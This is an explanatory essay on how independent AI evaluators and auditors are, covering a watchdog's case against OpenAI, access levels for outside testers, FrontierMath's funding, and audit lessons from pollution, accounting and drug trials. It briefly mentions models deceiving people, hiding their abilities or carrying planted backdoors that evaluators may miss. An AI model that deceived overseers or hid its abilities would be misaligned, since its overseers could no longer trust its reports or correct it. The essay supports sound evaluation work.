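OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies, compared OpenAI's safety report on the model with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. The accusation combines four claims, and the public evidence for them varies.

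1. *OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk.* Public evidence proves this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.
2. *That rating triggered a duty to add safeguards against misalignment*, such as the model deceiving people or hiding its abilities. Anyone can read the framework, but its meaning is in dispute. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the duty applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project's reading is therefore reasonable but not proven.
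3. *OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.* Its argument that it did not need them makes this likely. But an outsider who infers it from published documents cannot rule out measures that the company took and did not describe.
4. *OpenAI broke the law.* This depends on the two previous claims and on how a court would interpret the statute. Public documents can justify asking a regulator to investigate, but they cannot settle the question.

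The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the broader complaint that companies write the standards by which others judge them. OpenAI, for example, defended itself by relying on its own account of what its ambiguous wording had meant.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that outside experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models. An outsider can read what OpenAI promised about such use, but only someone with access to the company's systems can check whether the safeguards are running.

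### What each level of access leaves unseen

An uninvited examiner has signed no agreement with the company, so the company cannot narrow the scope, delay the report or ask for changes. But that examiner usually cannot see how the company trained a model, how its staff use it, or which models it has not released. An invited examiner may see all of this, but on terms the company sets, such as the nondisclosure agreements that GPT-4's early testers signed.

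*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. More access can reduce both missed dangers, where the test doesn't find a dangerous ability the model has, and false alarms, where the examiner overestimates what the model can do. The paper discusses missed dangers more than false alarms, so the last column of the table partly extends its reasoning.

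| Access | What the examiner can use | Dangers the examiner may miss | Where false alarms can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product only | The product as customers get it, with usage limits | Abilities hidden by the product's safeguards, and anything in an unreleased model | Too few tests to tell a pattern from a fluke |
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning before release, versions without safety training, basic facts about training and safeguards | Behaviour that only unusual inputs trigger, including deliberately planted "backdoors" | Treating what an unprotected version does as what customers will get |
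| AL2 | Also further training of the model, the probabilities behind its words, and the methods of the company's own tests | Behaviour that shows up only when someone inspects or alters the model's internals | Abilities that the examiner's own training added or strengthened |
| AL3 | Also full access to the internals, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports | Whatever current methods cannot detect | Misreading what the internals mean |

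If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer on average once in 2,000 attempts, a group that sends 600 requests through the public interface has about a three-in-four chance of never seeing one. An examiner with AL2 access can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and use those probabilities to estimate how likely the dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear.

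Short deadlines also limit what outside evaluators can establish. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week at most. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

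Besides wanting to keep their safeguards secret, companies have reason to limit access because an evaluator who can study a model's internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and on-site work can manage most of these risks. They think leading companies can already provide AL2, but they are more cautious about AL3. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full access to the internals of a closed commercial model, so the evidence that such access helps came from models that anyone can download.

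Downloadable models are an exception to the trade-off between access and independence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it runs on), anyone can inspect or retrain it without asking the developer, though the training data and the company's conduct may still be secret. COMPAS is another exception, because ProPublica got its data from a public body that had to release it whether or not Northpointe, the tool's developer, agreed. Laws can therefore change how much evidence outsiders can get without relying on the company.

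### Account bans, legal risk and safe harbours

A research group that sends 600 requests for help with a biological weapon may look like a persistent criminal to a company's monitoring system. The company can close the group's accounts for breaking its terms of service, which ends the study and prevents anyone in the group from repeating it. Raji and Buolamwini add that researchers risk breaching the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Gender Shades kept this risk low by using the products much as an ordinary software developer would. Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour often can't do that, because the company forbids the use they want to test.

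A legal safe harbour protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 supported both, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Deborah Raji, who led the Gender Shades follow-up, told the workshop that auditors had little protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security testing but need to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful output. Geiger also said that examples of research abandoned out of fear would help the case for reform. This suggests that advocates did not yet have many, although studies that never started are hard to count.

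Deciding who qualifies for protection is hard. If the company decides, it can leave out its harshest critics, and researchers who want protection have a reason to stay on good terms with it. If anyone can claim protection, people with bad intentions will claim it too. An outside body could review applications, but companies would have to accept its judgement about requests they consider dangerous. Bug bounties, in which a company pays people who report flaws, avoid the problem by giving permission in advance, but the company normally decides which flaws count.

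Researchers also need to know whom to tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that software security has settled rules for this and AI does not. A flaw in one company's model may affect every business that builds on that model. Gender Shades borrowed a practice from software security. It gave the companies several weeks' notice and then published its results regardless of how they responded, so they were not taken by surprise but could not block publication.

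A safe harbour would make it safer for outsiders to test what is already public, but it would not give them access to a company's minutes or unreleased models.

### The commentator's own biases

Outsiders choose what to study partly based on what they can access. ProPublica chose a Florida county partly because of the state's open-records laws. Gender Shades left out Google because Google had no public product for classifying gender at the time. Similarly, critics can check whether a company has broken precise promises in its safety documents, but a company that promises nothing can escape this kind of criticism altogether. The number of broken promises is therefore a poor guide to which company is most dangerous.

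Alarming results also attract more attention than reassuring ones. Few readers would be interested in an article reporting that a company followed its policy, so someone who checks ten policies may write only about the one a company seems to have broken. The Midas Project's tracker of policy changes and violations is useful, but it isn't a random sample of company conduct. ProPublica published its full method, but most readers probably saw the claim of bias before the tables of error rates, if they saw the tables at all.

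A commentator has no duty to ask the company for a response before publishing. ProPublica and Gender Shades both gave the companies a chance to respond, and ProPublica printed Northpointe's objection in the main article. A blogger who skips this step may miss a simple explanation, such as a safeguard described in a different document. The company can reply in public afterwards, but a correction may reach fewer people than the accusation.

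Outsiders who work without a company's cooperation can still have ties of their own. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the three companies tested. Microsoft's product did best overall, but the paper lists Gebru's employer on its first page, reports a 21% error rate for Microsoft on darker-skinned women, and explains the test in enough detail for others to repeat it. ProPublica disclosed that one of its funders, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, had developed a different risk score used in some of the same kinds of decisions. Neither tie shows that anyone distorted a result.

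### Two claims about uninvited audits

Some critics of company-approved testing hold that only uninvited audits are independent. Invited examiners need the company's permission to start and may want to be invited back, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Uninvited examiners don't have this incentive, an advantage that matters most when the findings would embarrass the company.

Uninvited examiners can still depend on funders, employers and audiences, and they often depend on the company for evidence. The Midas Project could compare only the documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and a company can close the account of a group testing its chatbot before the tests are finished. A company also doesn't always control the examiners it admits. A law could require it to admit an examiner chosen by someone else, or a contract could guarantee the examiner's right to publish.

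Brundage and colleagues and Lam and colleagues both include inside access in their definitions of an audit, which supports a version of the claim that uninvited work is never an audit. They are right when the question is how a company behaves, but ProPublica was asking how a product treated people. Even if the product's maker had given ProPublica access to its offices and formula, the arrest records would still have been the best evidence of how often the scores were wrong.

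Of the three cases, ProPublica comes closest to meeting the conditions for a formal audit. It had solid evidence and a clear measure, although its readers had never agreed that equal error rates were the right test of fairness. Gender Shades counts as an evaluation because it set no threshold that a product had to meet. The Midas Project could use the written criteria in OpenAI's own framework but could not get the evidence to show whether the safeguards existed. A practitioner working under ISAE 3000 would have had to qualify the conclusion on that point or decline to give one, whereas a commentator can publish the suspicion and let the company respond.

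## What independence means and why ties matter

*Gender Shades* tested Microsoft's product while one of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft Research. A tie like that raises the questions of whether it affected the author's judgement and whether a well-informed outsider would suspect that it had. The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA (2025), requires accountants who give assurance to be independent in both respects.

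Independence of mind means that no outside influence distorts the examiner's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding ties so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that they had compromised the examiner's integrity or objectivity. This hypothetical third party weighs every relevant fact that the examiner knows or ought to know, so an examiner who secretly owns shares in a developer can fail the test even if nobody finds out.

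Independence of mind and the appearance of independence don't always go together. An auditor whose sister runs the developer's safety team may judge its work with complete fairness and still look compromised to any sensible outsider. An auditor with no ties at all may privately want the company to succeed. IFAC's *Exploring The IESBA Code* explains that independence of mind is not enough, and that an impartial observer must also be able to see the auditor as independent. This is partly because an insurer that relies on a report about a chatbot company can find out who paid the auditor, but not what the auditor was thinking when they signed.

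### Five threats to independence

IESBA sorts the things that can compromise an accountant's judgement into five threats. They carry over to AI without much adjustment.

*Self-interest* is the threat that money or some other interest will influence the examiner. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In product standards, a user of the product is called a second party rather than a third. An informed outsider would want to know how a damaging report might affect the rest of the relationship, even though Accenture is big enough that it may not need Anthropic's money and its evaluators may be fair.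 According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

*Self-review* is the threat that examiners will go easy on their own earlier work. A firm that wrote a release committee's rules, and later reads the committee's minutes as its auditor, will be reluctant to report that the rules are useless. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations that verify AI systems should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They take the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley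 Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from providing certain other services.

*Advocacy* means promoting a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience helping businesses and governments deploy AI as an advantage, because Accenture knows how organisations use the technology. That experience could also be a problem, because if Accenture's consultants were urging a bank to adopt Claude, its evaluators would be in an awkward position when they found that Claude's safeguards didn't work. They would also have a financial reason to keep quiet, and IESBA recognises that one situation can create several threats.

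*Familiarity* is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the examiner too sympathetic. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. They cite Bogen and two co-authors, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups. If evaluators and developers share ideas about which dangers matter, even a strict evaluator may overlook the same things as the developer.

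*Intimidation* is the threat that real or perceived pressure will deter an examiner from being objective. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the account bans and legal threats that AI researchers risk as examples. The pressure can also be unspoken, because a research group that depends on a company's goodwill for next year's access can work out which findings the company would not welcome.

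An accountant who identifies a threat must decide whether an informed third party would consider it acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the cause, reduce the threat with safeguards, or turn down the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards for AI auditors, including public registers of conflicts and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. AEF-1, a standard that AI evaluators wrote for their own field, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Few people propose excluding everyone with a past connection, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blanket ban on people with prior ties to a leading developer as both impractical and undesirable.

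Most of these threats concern examiners who are too close to a company, but examiners can also be hostile to it. A consultant who works for a rival has an obvious interest in unfavorable findings, while someone who thinks the whole industry should shut down is harder to classify. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views don't determine the findings in advance, and they call for more research on how to detect ideological conflicts.

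### Independent in what respect?

People call an examiner "independent" for at least four reasons. An examiner is financially independent if it doesn't need the examined company's money, and organisationally independent if the company neither owns nor manages it. It is editorially independent if it is free to decide what to publish and when, and methodologically independent if it is free to decide what to test, how to test it and what the results mean.

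Auditors often have one kind of independence without another. The outsiders who tested GPT-4 before its release belonged to a separate nonprofit, but their nondisclosure agreements left them without editorial independence. A firm paid by a developer can have editorial independence without financial independence if its contract guarantees its right to publish. A company's own audit team may have methodological independence but no organisational independence. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) found internal evaluations more mature than independent ones, but warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves. A software trade group told NTIA that forcing companies to publish their self-assessments, one possible remedy, would make those assessments less thorough.

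An evaluator can depend on whoever lends it computers, even if the company that made the model is not involved. Adan and colleagues found this less obvious kind of dependence when they studied an international test of AI agents in 2025. Researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks about fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and co-authored the final report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Kenya's role in designing the test doesn't show that it could have repeated the test alone. Adan and colleagues also looked at twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them never achieved more than partial independence.

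*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets a minimum standard for independence. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the result.

### How much a tie changes a report's value

Ties do not make a report worthless, and an example with invented numbers can show how much they matter. Suppose 700 of 1,000 AI systems comply with a safety code. Before reading any report, a buyer should be 70% confident that a given system complies.

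An independent examiner passes 95% of compliant systems and 10% of non-compliant ones. A second examiner, whose income depends on the developers, passes 99% of compliant systems but also 60% of non-compliant ones. The table also includes a hostile critic, who passes only 40% of compliant systems and 1% of non-compliant ones.

| Examiner | Compliant systems passed (of 700) | Non-compliant systems passed (of 300) | Chance of compliance after a pass | Chance of compliance after a fail |
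|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 665 | 30 | 96% | 11% |
| Dependent | 693 | 180 | 79% | 6% |
| Hostile critic | 280 | 3 | 99% | 59% |

The independent examiner passes 695 systems, of which 665 comply, so a pass raises the buyer's confidence from 70% to about 96%. The dependent examiner passes 873 systems, of which 693 comply, and a pass raises confidence only to about 79%. The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

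odds of compliance after a pass = odds before × (share of compliant systems that pass ÷ share of non-compliant systems that pass)

Before any report, the odds that the system is good are 7 to 3. A pass from the independent examiner multiplies those odds by 9.5 (95 ÷ 10), while a pass from the dependent examiner multiplies them by only 1.65 (99 ÷ 60). The dependent examiner is less credible because it approves 60% of bad systems, compared with 10% for the independent examiner.

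A tie makes a passing report weaker evidence of compliance, but it can make a failing report stronger evidence of noncompliance. The independent examiner fails 305 systems, 35 of which comply, so a system that fails has an 11% chance of complying. The dependent examiner fails 127, only 7 of which comply, so the chance is about 6%. An examiner who fails a system despite badly wanting to pass it probably has a compelling reason.

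A dependent examiner's failing report isn't always more convincing than an independent one's. It is in this example because the tie reduced mistaken failures proportionally more than correct ones. The share of compliant systems that failed fell from 5% to 1%, while the share of non-compliant systems that failed fell from 90% to 40%. If the dependent examiner had failed 4% of the compliant systems instead of 1%, a system it failed would have a 19% chance of being compliant, and its failing reports would be weaker evidence than the independent examiner's. Even when each failing report is more convincing, buyers see far fewer of them. The dependent examiner passes 180 of the 300 non-compliant systems, six times as many as the independent one.

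A hostile critic, such as a long-standing opponent of the company, has the opposite bias, so its praise is stronger evidence than its criticism. The critic condemns 717 systems, including 420 that comply, so a bad review lowers the buyer's confidence only from 70% to 59%. A good review raises it to 99%.

In practice, nobody knows these percentages, and factors other than independence affect them too. An examiner with no ties but little skill might pass 80% of compliant systems and 50% of non-compliant ones. A pass from that examiner would raise the buyer's confidence to 79%, the same as a pass from the dependent expert.

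### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's ties to an AI company concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the nonprofit Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch did not publish the problems, and many people assumed that no AI company could see them or train on them.

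On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" in the fifth version of its paper. The first four versions had not acknowledged this support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed nondisclosure agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking. A member of Epoch's staff apologised in the comments and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open.

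Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract let Epoch tell the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch conceded that many never heard this.

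Epoch was organisationally independent and could publish whatever scores it found, but it depended on OpenAI's money for FrontierMath and could not freely disclose this. The secrecy mattered more than usual because it concealed that OpenAI could see the answers. People trusted the benchmark partly because they thought no developer could see them.

OpenAI had also run the test behind the 25% figure in-house. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January that Epoch had not yet verified the result, though he personally believed it was legitimate. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and OpenAI's reported position was that it had not used them to guide o3's development at all. Commenters on LessWrong pointed out that a company can honor a promise not to train on the problems and still test many versions of a model on them, keeping whatever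 changes raise the score. None of this shows that OpenAI did so, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it.

The economist Paul Romer took the least charitable view. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the 50 reserved problems were a sham because OpenAI could see the questions and pay mathematicians to solve them. That argument doesn't depend on his hostility to the industry, and it does show that the protection was incomplete. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3. He based this prediction on a general belief that technology companies lie when it benefits them, so readers who don't share that belief have much less reason to accept it. Epoch has since run its own tests of OpenAI models, including o4-mini.

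Even if the 50 problems had been kept perfectly secret, comparing a model's results on them with its results on the other problems could have revealed a large unfair advantage but would easily have missed a small one, because a model that can really solve a quarter of such problems will usually get anywhere from 7 to 19 of the 50 right.

Epoch's disclosure has changed a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results page for the hardest problems, carries a permanent notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice beside its chart. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its projects with OpenAI and other developers, and commits Epoch to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access. It also discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds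 in AI and semiconductor stocks. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, so by their standard it would matter which shares Epoch owns and whether it holds them directly. OpenAI still has exclusive access, and although readers who know this can discount a score for OpenAI's models, they can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it.

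Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The admission is easy to believe because Epoch had little to gain from exaggerating its own mistakes. If anything, a sceptic might have expected milder findings, since Epoch was reviewing its own work and lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. But the corrections may also raise the scores of AI developers, including OpenAI, because models lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong.

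### Is it a fallacy to judge a report by its author's ties?

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting an argument because of who makes it. A valid proof is still valid if a tobacco company's scientist publishes it. On this view, asking who paid for an AI audit is a distraction, or worse, a way to smear people without reading their work. Critics can easily abuse the question, because almost everyone who knows enough to examine advanced AI systems has some connection to the people who build them.

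The objection holds for arguments and evidence that readers can check. Northpointe had an obvious commercial interest in defending COMPAS, but anyone could test its argument against ProPublica's own table, so that interest was no reason to reject the argument. Barenstein later found a serious mistake in the data behind that table by studying the data rather than anyone's motives.

Readers of a signed audit conclusion, by contrast, can't see the evidence behind it. The auditor is therefore like a witness, and courts have good reason to ask whether a witness stands to gain. In the invented example, the buyer learned only "pass" or "fail". What the buyer could infer from that result depended on how often the examiner passes bad systems, and a tie is evidence about that rate.

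Leading AI companies show a lot of the evidence only to examiners. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access to information it can't publish, and relies on them to share their evidence and conclusions. The more a report depends on such access, the more its readers depend on the examiner. Examiners can help by showing which parts of a report rely on non-public evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced its conclusions. A reader can check the other parts directly and consider METR's ties only for the marked ones.

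Ties still matter a little when all the evidence is public, because someone chose what to include. Every sentence in a report can be true and checkable even if the author left out a test that went badly. The omission need not be dishonest. IESBA's list of common biases includes confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. An examiner who likes a company may stop looking for problems sooner.

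It is a fallacy to conclude that a report is false because its examiner has a tie. A pass from the dependent examiner still raised the buyer's confidence from 70% to 79%, so a buyer who ignored the report would have been worse informed. But it would also be a mistake for the buyer to treat the report as if it came from the independent examiner and raise their confidence to 96%.

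## What happens when the examined company pays

Nobody has measured how often AI examiners pass systems that ought to fail. Researchers have measured something similar in other fields, because most auditors work under an auditee-pays model, in which the examined company chooses and pays its examiner. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and many borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. Stan reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord will also each hire their own AI auditor.

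### A randomised trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the air emissions and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the system had good safeguards, including some that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator renewed every two years and could withdraw for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

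Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this market with the regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The commercial auditor who complained in Federal News Network that careless firms were undercutting careful ones had the same worry about technology audits.

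The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
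- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare each auditor's reading with one the colleges took at the same place soon afterwards.

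| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% of them exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to seem implausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

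Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported differently depending on which system a factory was in. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the result.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely cut off a factory's electricity or threatened closure unless pollution was far above the limit. Part of the difference also came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

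### Why the trial cannot say which change worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. Some parts probably would not have worked alone anyway. An auditor who cares only about money will falsify a reading when

G > p × L

Here G is what the auditor gains by pleasing the factory, including the money saved by not taking samples, p is the chance that the auditor is caught, and L is what the auditor then loses. Random assignment and central payment reduce G, because the factory can no longer reward or dismiss the auditor. Re-checks raise p. Better pay raises L, because an auditor who loses a certificate loses more income.

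If nobody re-checks, the chance of being caught is close to zero and better pay achieves little, since the auditor can take the money and still invent the readings. Even a modest rate of re-checking helps a lot. If each visit has a 20% chance of being re-checked by the colleges, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked.

The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system. Neither comparison was randomised, so other causes are possible, but both suggest that checking the auditors mattered. A proposal that copies only the central pool might not achieve the 80% reduction.

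Duflo and colleagues estimated, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warned that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor who records a pollution reading without taking a sample does so knowingly, but psychologists who study auditors are more concerned with sincere mistakes. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction".

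Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The difference is modest, and on a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the company's figures, it was not statistically significant. But there was no real client and no money at stake, and the auditors had reason to be careful, because all had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that the Enron scandal destroyed, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

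In a second experiment, members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. Experts had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned a cash bonus if their private estimates came close to that figure. Only the researchers would see these estimates, so the advisers gained nothing by favouring their clients. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was more than $4 million below the experts' valuation.

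Some advisers received a fixed fee, others a share of the client's gains, and others a chance of future business. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates, but with only 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It did find bias among advisers on a fixed fee, and the bias appeared again in a third experiment, where every adviser was paid that way. The bias looked smaller among advisers who never met their clients, though that difference may have been due to chance.

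These results don't necessarily conflict with Gujarat's, where changing the incentives greatly improved the auditors' honesty, because the tasks were different. A pollution reading has a right answer that someone else can measure, while the accounting cases called for judgement. AI audits involve both kinds of task. If a firm sends a chatbot 600 requests for help making a biological weapon and counts the refusals, a second team can repeat the count. If the firm has to decide whether a developer's argument for releasing the model is convincing, a re-check gives only a second opinion. Changing who pays may also do little to change the judgement of an examiner who still thinks of the developer as the client.

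### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better look at it. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than those who did not know.

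An adviser who discloses a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because the warning makes exaggeration feel fair. Cain's doctoral dissertation examined the shortcomings of disclosure and which organisations might reduce or worsen them. According to Martin's summary of their article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore expected the same problem in auditing after the US reforms of 2002. They thought investors could not accurately adjust for a disclosed conflict, and that disclosing it might increase the auditor's bias.

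A guessing game with coins is very different from an audit. The advisers had no professional reputation to protect and could not refuse the arrangement. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they had to disclose it. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging conflicts before a developer and an examiner sign a contract than by informing readers of the finished report.

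### What sponsors do to drug studies

The closest parallel to a developer paying for tests of its own model is a drug company paying for trials of its own drug. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

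The industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference. A sponsor can still influence the result by comparing its drug with a weak rival, choosing a favorable dose, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. The review compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random.

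This applies fairly directly to AI evaluations. A developer could limit a report to its best safeguard, or choose an examiner whose methods rarely find anything. Readers might find no errors in the report, but they would also need to know whether any results went unpublished.

### Enron and what the US changed

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In 2002 a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already closed. Congress responded to the scandal with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a nonprofit board to license, inspect and fine the auditors of listed companies. The act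 also limited the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. It gave independent directors rather than managers the job of hiring the auditor, but the company still pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that the board's inspectors reviewed 312 audits by six large firms in 2025 and found serious deficiencies in an average of 13%, an improvement on earlier results. The inspectors do not choose audits purely at random, so the rate for all audits may differ, and we can't tell from this figure which reform helped. Still, the inspections show that auditors can be checked regularly even when the companies they audit pay them, and hardly anyone checks AI auditors this way.

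Some of these reforms are beginning to appear in AI. Stan reports that the companies in the White House accord aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. Reviewing compliance is a smaller role than choosing the auditor, but a committee could do both.

### Few examiners, and access instead of fees

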